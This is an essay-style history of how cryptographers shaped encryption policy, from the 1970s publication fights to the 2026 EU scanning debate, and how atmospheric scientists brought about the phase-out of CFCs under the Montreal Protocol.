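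Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 23 and 5. Ann chooses a secret number, 3. She raises 5 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 10. Ben chooses 7, does the same and sends back 17. Ann then raises 17 to the power of 3 and Ben raises 10 to the power of 7. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17, but neither secret number. She could find the secrets here by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

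With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys. The company that carries the messages can't read them, so it can't give the police a readable copy. A government that wants one has to make the company change its product, for example by storing spare keys or checking messages on the phone before encrypting them.

Once researchers publish an encryption method, any competent programmer can implement it, and once someone gives the program away, anyone can copy it. Researchers and programmers can therefore deploy encryption largely through publication and free software, without a factory or permission from an employer or a government.

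In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, partly because he feared that Congress would restrict encryption. American law let him share it at home but not export it without a licence, and copies soon spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case three years later. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin), a study of American encryption policy in the 1990s, reports that few people adopted PGP because it was so hard to use. Most people first used strong encryption later, in companies' browsers and phones, well after the technology had spread too widely to be withdrawn.

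### The dispute over publishing research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had used no secret material. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing work on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

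Hellman had already asked the agency which topics he should avoid, and its staff had refused to tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publication was legal, but added that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you." Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at a conference that October. The lawyer thought a professor could survive a long court case better than the students could, so Hellman gave the talks while they stood beside him on stage.

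Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, visited universities in California to find out why academics cared about cryptography, which had interested mainly governments and drug dealers. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt strong encryption, and he sought a law to control research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act and its secrecy rules. An internal NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

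The researchers had leverage because they had already published their work, and a secrecy law could not have made it secret again. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a public-key system invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical report.

Inman settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers let the NSA review their papers before publication. The scheme lasted about ten years and collapsed as uses for encryption multiplied.

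Diffie and Hellman campaigned loudly, but unsuccessfully, for the government to use a longer key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which it was preparing for banks and other businesses. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and it compromised on 56 with IBM, the standard's designer. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find by trial and error than a 64-bit one.

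The researchers opposed Inman's bill, which would fail if Congress did nothing. They also wanted a longer key, but that required a standards office to overrule the NSA after IBM had already agreed to the compromise.

Blocking the bill also hurt the NSA less than the agency had feared. Inman recalled that for years afterwards hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so the agency could still read much of the foreign traffic it had expected to lose. He came to share Hellman's concern about unprotected private computers. Hellman regretted listening to his ego rather than trying to work out what was right.

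### The Clipper chip and spare keys

By the early 1990s the FBI feared that criminals would soon have telephones it couldn't tap. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of every key for the government to use. The first product to use it was the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Federal agencies would store the keys and release them to investigators who had a court order.

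With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to recover the key. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check used only a 16-bit checksum. A block of random data therefore had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could try random blocks until one passed. A criminal could then use the government's encryption while sending a block that was useless to investigators.

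This flaw was damaging because it defeated the government's purpose for the system. Other researchers could repeat the test, so officials couldn't dismiss the result as a difference of opinion. But the administration did not give up key escrow. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies, rather than federal agencies, hold the spare keys, and began calling the policy "key recovery".

That October Vice President Al Gore offered to raise the export limit from 40-bit to 56-bit keys for two years for companies that promised to develop key recovery. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than fifty eventually belonged. It isn't clear how many intended to build it. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA Data Security was a member, wrote in 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

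In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer security experts, including Diffie and Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They set aside civil liberties and asked whether the policy could work. Investigators wanted to get keys quickly, at any hour and without the user's knowledge. A system that allowed this would have to store an enormous number of keys, and thieves or corrupt staff could exploit the same access. The experts concluded that building such a system securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field".

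Other researchers challenged the export rules in court. Phil Karn asked to export a disk containing computer code from a book already on sale abroad. The State Department classed the disk as a defence article, and a judge in Washington dismissed his lawsuit in March 1996. In Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in California, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that computer code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The government moved civilian encryption to a different set of rules. Patel found those unconstitutional too, but the government could keep enforcing them while it appealed.

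Key escrow was no longer politically viable by the end of 1997. The export limits lasted longer. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies sell products with strong encryption to most foreign customers after a single review. Officials had to change existing rules to loosen the export limits, whereas dropping key escrow only meant abandoning a proposal.

### Who defeated key escrow?

The final policy was close to what the cryptographers had asked for, but American technology companies had wanted the same thing. Jarvis and Martin, of Royal Holloway, University of London, tried to find out which group had more influence. They approached 55 people and interviewed 11, including former officials, lobbyists and privacy campaigners. They concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive and that technical arguments had "at most a minor impact".

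The best source for this view is Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Companies argued that foreigners would avoid products whose keys the American government could obtain and buy from other countries instead. An industry survey in 1993 had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The companies' case grew stronger in 1997, when neither the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, nor the European Commission supported key escrow.

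McConnell also recalled the briefings for the president never mentioning the court cases. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought instead that the rulings were the main cause and that industry had little influence, although he worked further from the White House than McConnell did.

Jarvis and Martin give two reasons for doubting the cryptographers' influence. First, Blaze published his finding in 1994, but the policy lasted until 1997. Second, officials did not have to believe that key escrow was perfectly secure to support it; they could accept some extra risk to everyone's data in return for catching criminals. The second reason is stronger. The first shows only that Blaze's finding wasn't enough by itself to end the policy, and the plan dropped in 1997 was no longer the one he had tested.

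The interviews also contain evidence of the cryptographers' influence. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the organisation that coordinated the 1997 report, said that it "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing." He had reason to praise the report, but the effect he describes is plausible, since the NSA had always been able to claim superior knowledge. Of the report's eleven authors, only Bruce Schneier was interviewed.

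Diffie also gave industry a large part of the credit, although he had good reason to credit his fellow cryptographers. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, he and Susan Landau, a mathematician who studies surveillance policy, described the export rules of 2000 as the result of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government.

The cryptographers probably needed industry's help to defeat key escrow, which companies probably would have fought even without the 1997 report. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper was announced, said that without industry, privacy groups and academics could have put up a fight but might not have won. Officials found the companies' argument hard to test. Baker thought key escrow might have been made acceptable to foreign customers, but said that "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

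Yet the companies' argument that foreign firms could take American customers depended partly on cryptographers having already made their methods public. Had the NSA kept public-key cryptography secret in the 1970s, a small company in another country would have found it much harder to offer a rival product. The cryptographers' publications may therefore have contributed more to the outcome than the advice they gave twenty years later.

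### Weakening encryption in secret

Governments could also get access without winning a public argument. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing Bullrun, an American and British programme to defeat widely used encryption. Its methods included influencing technical standards and getting companies to put weaknesses into their products. According to a British document from 2010, the NSA had been making an aggressive effort for the past decade, so the effort began at about the time the export limits ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in secret methods because it had lost the public dispute.

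One affected standard was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the two fixed values in its design could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. The researchers couldn't show that anyone had done so. The method stayed in the official American standard, and RSA, the successor to Bidzos's company, used it by default in a product for software developers.

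In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that leaked classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The standards agency then told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. The demonstration had been public for six years, but the agency changed its decision only after the leak. Companies that had publicly opposed spare keys did not protect users either, since one of the best known had shipped the flawed method.

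The cryptographers' victory in 1997 still mattered even though agencies covertly weakened encryption. A law requiring key escrow would have applied to everybody, whereas agencies had to find or create each hidden weakness separately and could lose it when researchers looked closely. But a government that abandons a proposal may still pursue its aim. Judged against that aim, the cryptographers influenced the law more than they influenced how much the NSA could read.

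### New demands for access since 2015

Apple and other companies strengthened the encryption on their products after Snowden's leaks, and police again complained that they were losing evidence. In July 2015 several of the experts who wrote the 1997 report published *Keys Under Doormats* with other colleagues. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that guaranteed access for governments would be more dangerous than it would have been in the 1990s, because people now relied on networked computers for far more. Modern messaging systems also delete keys after use so that a thief can't unlock old messages, and storing the keys would undo that protection. The Obama administration decided that autumn not to ask Congress for a law requiring access.

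In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a terrorist. It dropped the case after reportedly getting into the phone through an outside company that knew of a technical weakness, so no court settled whether the FBI could force Apple to help.

Governments and companies then considered client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks messages or photos before encryption. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to scan for images of child sexual abuse, but postponed it after protests. Many of the same experts then published *Bugs in Our Pockets* that October, which argued that such scanning was in effect mass interception on everyone's own device. Apple abandoned its plan the following year.

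Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups that the company had designed to be unreadable even to itself. Because the order was secret, cryptographers had no chance to examine the demand beforehand. Apple refused to build the access and instead withdrew the stronger protection from British users. American officials objected to the order, and in August they announced that Britain had agreed to back down, but within weeks the press reported a new order covering only British users.

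### The European child-abuse regulation

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could require messaging services to search all their users' messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse. Researchers have written five open letters about it since July 2023. The latest, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatures from 34 countries on 1 December 2026.

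The signatories object on practical grounds as well as on privacy. Services find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but recent research shows that people can alter an image to avoid a match or create an innocent-looking one that causes a false match. Detecting new images or attempts to groom children is even harder. According to the letter, nobody can build a reliable system with an error rate below a few percent.

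Wrongly flagging even 1 percent of legal photos would be a serious problem. Suppose people send 100 million photos a day, and 1,000 of them are illegal. A system that catches 90 percent of the illegal photos and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would report 900 illegal photos and about a million legal ones. Police would have to look through more than a thousand legal photos for each illegal one.

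The researchers have so far got more of what they want on encrypted messages than on unencrypted ones. By May 2026, negotiators for the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the law, according to leaked documents published in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). But in July the EU again allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, under temporary rules that last until April 2028. Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that do so. The researchers oppose this too, and want scanning limited to suspects identified by a judge.

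Parliament had the power to make the researchers' advice on encryption a condition of negotiations. According to a July document cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), it refused to discuss detection unless the law protected end-to-end encryption. France later described the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession by governments to Parliament. The governments' own lawyers had also advised that searching everyone's messages was illegal. Parliament's bargaining power and this legal advice are strong alternative explanations for the exclusion, although the researchers' repeated warnings probably helped members of Parliament defend their position.

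The exclusion of encrypted messages is now in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, has proposed in a leaked paper to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that child-protection groups are pressing for the law, and that one of them, the Internet Watch Foundation, told the Irish government that children were at risk unless negotiators agreed on it without delay. As of 5 December, the negotiators had not settled their main disagreements and were due to meet on 8 December.

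### When officials need a technical answer

Cryptographers have an easier time advising officials who only want to know whether a system is secure. Large quantum computers could break the public-key methods now in use, so governments are moving to replacements. Many of these are based on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on these problems that one of its AI models had found, including a new quantum attack on some of them.

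The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, quickly examined the attack. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break the two main American lattice-based standards. The group expected the attack to improve but advised governments and companies to keep moving to the new methods. On 3 December the US standards agency announced that it had assessed the results and was still confident in its standards.

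An AI model made the discovery, but people still turned to cryptographers to learn what it meant for systems in use. That is good evidence that people value their judgement, but much weaker evidence that they influenced policy, because the panel advised everyone to continue with an existing plan and the agency might well have reached the same conclusion on its own.

### Why cryptographers kept their influence

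Cryptographers have often defended the status quo. Dempsey pointed out that inertia now favours the industry, because strong encryption stays in use unless a government acts. Inertia also helped cryptographers oppose the research bill of the 1970s and a new American law in 2015. But it can't explain the end of the export limits in 2000. Those limits would have continued if officials had done nothing, and cryptographers got them removed only when much of the computer industry was also demanding it.

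The European dispute also fits the idea that company support helps researchers influence policy. The same researchers used the same letters to oppose scanning both encrypted and unencrypted messages. They made progress on encrypted messages, where scanning would require companies to redesign their products, but lost on unencrypted messages, which several large companies already wanted to scan. Scanning unencrypted messages was also an established practice, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the companies' wishes from that of inertia. Company support wasn't always necessary, since researchers avoided a secrecy law in the 1970s, when few businesses yet bought encryption.

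Cryptographers' ability to demonstrate flaws explains less of their influence on policy than they might hope. Blaze's test embarrassed the government but did not end key escrow, and the 2007 discovery did not remove a suspect standard. Diffie and Hellman's warning about the short DES key remained an estimate for twenty years, until a digital rights group built a machine in 1998 for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The government had already begun looking for a replacement by then.

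Demonstrating a flaw gives experts the most influence when the flaw defeats the decision-maker's own aim. A standards agency wants its standards to be secure, so proof of a practical attack would force it to respond. A police force that wants to read messages may accept a system that leaves everyone somewhat less safe. Cryptographers can show that this risk exists, but someone else decides whether to take it.

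If the EU eventually permits scanning of encrypted messages, inertia and company support will both look weaker as explanations for cryptographers' influence. Cryptographers will have lost even though hundreds of millions of people already used the technology and the makers of the main encrypted messaging services supported them.

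## CFCs and the scientists who studied the ozone layer

The scientists who warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in a weaker position than the cryptographers. They wanted to restrict products that people had been buying for more than forty years, and large companies opposed them. As outside experts, they had no labour to withhold, so they could offer only evidence. For eleven years their evidence led to little more than limits on spray cans, but by 1990 governments had agreed to phase out CFCs.

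### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronic circuits.

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. The same light splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and two reactions follow:

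Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a free oxygen atom bonds with the one the chlorine took, releasing the chlorine to react with more ozone. Chlorine is a catalyst, meaning the reactions don't use it up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

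CFC-11, a common ingredient of foam, lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere on average, and CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100. Modest cuts in emissions could not stop such long-lived chemicals from building up. For example, if the atmosphere holds 100 tonnes of a CFC and destroys 1 tonne a year while people release 6, the total grows by 5 tonnes a year. If people halve their releases to 3 tonnes, it still grows by 2. It stops growing only when releases fall to 1 tonne, a cut of more than 80 percent. If people waited for visible damage before acting, that damage would last for decades.

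### The warning and the ban on spray cans

Americans had already argued about the ozone layer in the early 1970s, during the debate over supersonic airliners, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on CFCs in *Nature*. They estimated that CFCs could stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time.

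The scientists who warned that CFCs could destroy ozone had no measurements showing that it was disappearing. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Other companies moved sooner. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of spray cans, gave up CFCs about a year after the warning, around the time Oregon banned CFC sprays. In 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules.

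The ban is good evidence of the two chemists' influence, since officials would have had no reason to consider it without their prediction. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but the ban was cheap because manufacturers could switch to less expensive hydrocarbon propellants and consumers could buy pumps and roll-on sticks. It did not cover refrigerators, foam and solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace.

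The European Community did much less, although it had the same alternatives. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator, complained that the Community showed "scant interest in CFCs" and waited until 1980 to cut their use in sprays by 30 percent from 1976 levels.

### Why progress stopped

Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if people kept releasing CFCs at roughly the same rate.

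| Year | Estimated eventual loss of ozone | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent | US officials were preparing the ban on sprays |
| 1979 | About 16 percent | The US was leaving other uses alone |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | International talks had just begun |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | Negotiators disagreed about whether to set any limits |

Estimates of ozone loss changed as chemists measured reaction speeds more accurately. Each revision was ordinary scientific progress, but together the revisions made the theory look unreliable, and the falling estimates after 1979 made delay look sensible.

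Predicted ozone damage was highest around 1979, but governments did not act most firmly then. In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting total American CFC production. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the proposal, and the Reagan administration let it drop.

A lack of knowledge about substitutes also held the scientists back. Atmospheric chemists could explain what chlorine did to ozone, but not how engineers could clean circuit boards without CFCs. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, the policy scholar Edward Parson discusses two 1979 studies of how far the United States could cut CFC use. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the country could cut use by at most 25 percent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee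 put the limit at 50 percent. Both relied heavily on information from industry.

DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980. The likely substitutes would cost more, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. World CFC production recovered, and by 1984 it was higher than before the spray-can bans.

### The ozone hole and the first cuts

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone above their research station. The average October ozone level there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. At ground-level temperature and pressure, the ozone would have formed a pure layer about 3 millimetres thick in the 1960s and about 2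 millimetres thick in 1984.

Nobody had predicted the ozone hole, and scientists did not yet agree on its cause. Some suspected chlorine, while others proposed changes in wind or solar activity. Negotiators therefore left the hole out of the formal case for controls and relied on a large international assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published in 1986. The roughly 150 scientists who contributed found that the amount of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in ten years and that continued releases would substantially deplete ozone in the next century.

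Pressure was also growing inside the United States. An environmental group's lawsuit had led the EPA to accept a 1987 deadline for deciding whether to regulate. In September 1986 the industry alliance announced that it could accept an international limit on growth in production, which would at least bind foreign competitors too.

American negotiators wanted an eventual 95 percent cut in CFCs, while the European Community preferred to freeze production capacity. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and required industrial countries to cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. The EPA had calculated that a cut of about 85 percent was needed just to stabilise the amount of CFCs in the air. Scientists had put CFCs on the agenda, but governments settled on the 50 percent cut by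 bargaining.

### DuPont's three weeks in March

During the final weeks of negotiation, research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. Ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide rose steeply. The flights confirmed that chlorine was responsible, though Antarctic weather contributed. Winter winds circling the pole trap frigid air in which clouds form (NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns.

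Three senators reminded DuPont's chairman of the company's old promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, published its review of measurements from around the world. After correcting errors in the older records, the panel found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter. Nine days later DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would phase them out.

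The Trends Panel's report best explains the reversal, because DuPont's commercial position had hardly changed in three weeks. But the Senate had voted 83 to 0 on 14 March to ratify the Montreal Protocol, so the company also knew that controls were coming and might soon get stricter.

### How the expert panels work

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years, using expert assessments. Four panels began work in 1988, covering atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged after the first round.

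The 2026 assessment shows how the scientific panel works. Hundreds of experts contribute, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). According to NOAA's timetable, authors had to deliver second drafts by the end of January, and outside scientists reviewed the chapters in April. The assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. Authors met in Geneva in July to agree on the summary, and the full report was due in December.

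Governments discuss the findings at their annual meetings. They can tighten limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers by adopting an adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, without a new treaty or a vote in each parliament. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

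Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol matter for experts because they let governments respond to new evidence before political interest fades or opponents organise in dozens of capitals. In London in 1990, governments replaced the protocol's 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, with help from a fund that richer countries paid for. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls this the "start and strengthen" approach.

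President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee on his own, but no single government can close the ozone panels. Officials also have to keep asking for the panels' advice, because the treaty schedules the reviews.

### Engineers who made substitutes credible

The organisers of the technology panel recognised that companies had most of the knowledge the panel needed. According to Parson, they set up separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses, and filled them mainly with engineers from firms that used CFCs. They at first excluded experts from the firms that made CFCs, because negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction, but admitted these experts in 1990.

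Many of these engineers designed and maintained equipment that depended on CFCs. They had good reason to help once the protocol was in place. Their companies needed to comply, and even the largest could not match the combined experience of a panel's working group. Members also learned where markets were heading and won the respect of leading engineers at rival firms.

Electronics manufacturers had used a CFC to wash residue off circuit boards after soldering, and American military specifications assumed this method. Early in 1988, AT&T and a small chemical company announced a cleaner made with compounds found in citrus peel. Engineers elsewhere changed the soldering process so that many boards did not need washing. The solvent groups brought together people with this experience, who could tell governments which products could change and how quickly.

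The panel often reported that countries could cut CFCs further and faster than people had thought, and its forecasts usually proved right or slightly cautious. Members might have promoted their own products, so the organisers mixed makers of competing substitutes with customers who would bear the cost of switching too soon, all of whom knew enough to challenge an exaggerated claim.

Parson thinks the timing was crucial, because the panel started shortly after governments agreed on the 50 percent cut. In 1979, companies that hoped to prevent regulation had no reason to help prove it feasible. Where panel members later believed they could block further controls, they again contributed little and the reports were weak. The engineers had known much of the relevant information for years, but governments could use it only after committing to act.

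### Why the controls came when they did

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit to the scientists and their allies, whom he regards as an epistemic community. He argues that they affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules by persuading individuals and gaining control of some of the channels governments used to make decisions. In his view, they mattered most by influencing the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed the choices facing everyone else.

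Haas's account fits the American lead, but he defines the community broadly. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* reproduces his membership list, which includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick and John Negroponte of the State Department. If officials who run a policy count as members of the community, the claim that the community influenced that policy is partly true by definition. The community existed long before 1985 but needed the ozone hole, or something like it, to break the deadlock, much as Haas's general theory would predict.

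In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Parson puts more weight on formal assessments. He argues that even a well-known and well-supported scientific claim could fail to change anyone's behaviour until an authoritative assessment backed it. This explains why the 1974 warning took so long to produce a treaty, and DuPont's reversal supports it. But the Trends Panel had also found new evidence that ozone was disappearing over populated areas, so it is unclear how much of the reversal was due to the report's authority and how much to its alarming findings. The two accounts are also compatible, since Robert Watson of NASA, who is on Haas's list, organised both the 1986 assessment and the Trends Panel.

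Another explanation is that the benefits of controlling CFCs exceeded the costs by so much that a government hardly needed scientists to lobby it. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, cutting CFCs would have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion.

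The low cost better explains why the agreement lasted than why it was reached in 1987. Spray cans were cheap to change in Europe too, yet the European Community hesitated for years. According to the best studies available in 1979, deep cuts were impossible at any price. Assessing the benefits also required experts, since the EPA could estimate future cancers only by using scientists' estimates of ozone loss. In *Contrasting approaches*, Benedick (1999) objects to "revisionists" who, frustrated by climate negotiations, came to call Montreal an easy victory. He was defending his own achievement, but the decade of deadlock supports his objection.

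A less flattering explanation is that producers acted in their own interest. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) emphasises that companies controlled the technology, which gave them power over what governments could realistically demand. He sees "an element of truth" in the usual view that regulation forced companies to innovate. DuPont expected to sell substitutes at higher prices than CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity, and global rules would stop rivals from undercutting it.

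DuPont's interest in selling substitutes helps to explain why it supported the later phase-out so readily. It explains less well why the company fought regulation before 1986, when it could have sought the same protected market. Selling substitutes became attractive only once restrictions seemed likely, and they seemed likely largely because of the scientific evidence.

The case of CFCs suggests that experts can win more than small concessions after deployment. Outside experts helped end a profitable technology some sixty years after it came into use. But by the time governments agreed on a complete phase-out, the largest maker of CFCs was no longer resisting. The scientists' evidence probably mattered most between 1985 and 1988, when it made regulation likely enough for companies to start planning for it.

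### Illegal CFC-11

The experts kept tracking CFC emissions after the phase-out. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25 percent, or 13,000 tonnes, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so someone was probably making it illegally.

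Environmental investigators soon found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Governments asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate, and China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

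The researchers did not need a new treaty, because every government had already agreed to ban CFC production. China had promised to prevent the emissions that instruments were now detecting, so measuring them was enough to embarrass it into enforcing its own rules. Investigators' interviews also helped, because air samples could identify the region the emissions came from but not the factory.

A similar discrepancy has been harder to resolve for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release while making another refrigerant. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions would produce. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments asked for more scientific analysis but only encouraged one another to share emissions data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

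### Replacing the replacements

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs gradually. The reductions should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 ozone assessment as summarised in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Because the treaty did not already cover HFCs, governments could not use its quick adjustment procedure and needed an amendment, which 25 countries had still not ratified in July 2026.

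Commercial interests again made agreement easier. Large American manufacturers supported the Kigali Amendment, and some owned patents on newer refrigerants that could replace HFCs.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA says it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their peak level, reached in 2000.

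The treaty still lets companies make ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, which factories turn into other products, and this exemption could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Governments allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions are far higher than those assumptions implied. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade. The summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of December.

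Governments also decide which questions the panels may examine. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information on nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming and is not controlled by the Montreal Protocol. Lesotho withdrew the proposal immediately after introducing it, but delegates still argued heatedly about the subject, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Restricting nitrous oxide would affect fertiliser use around the world, whereas only a few companies made most CFCs.

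Governments also give less weight to advice about money. The technology panel first estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). In November governments settled on $695 million, a little over half of the lowest estimate. Nearly half of the $695 million was left over from earlier years.

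Scientists may also become less able to detect future violations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the means of tracking the recovery are disappearing. In Kigali, governments discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. Scientists located the source of the illegal CFC-11 partly because South Korea and Japan had instruments downwind of it, and much of the world still has no such instruments.

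## Social media and the people who built and studied it

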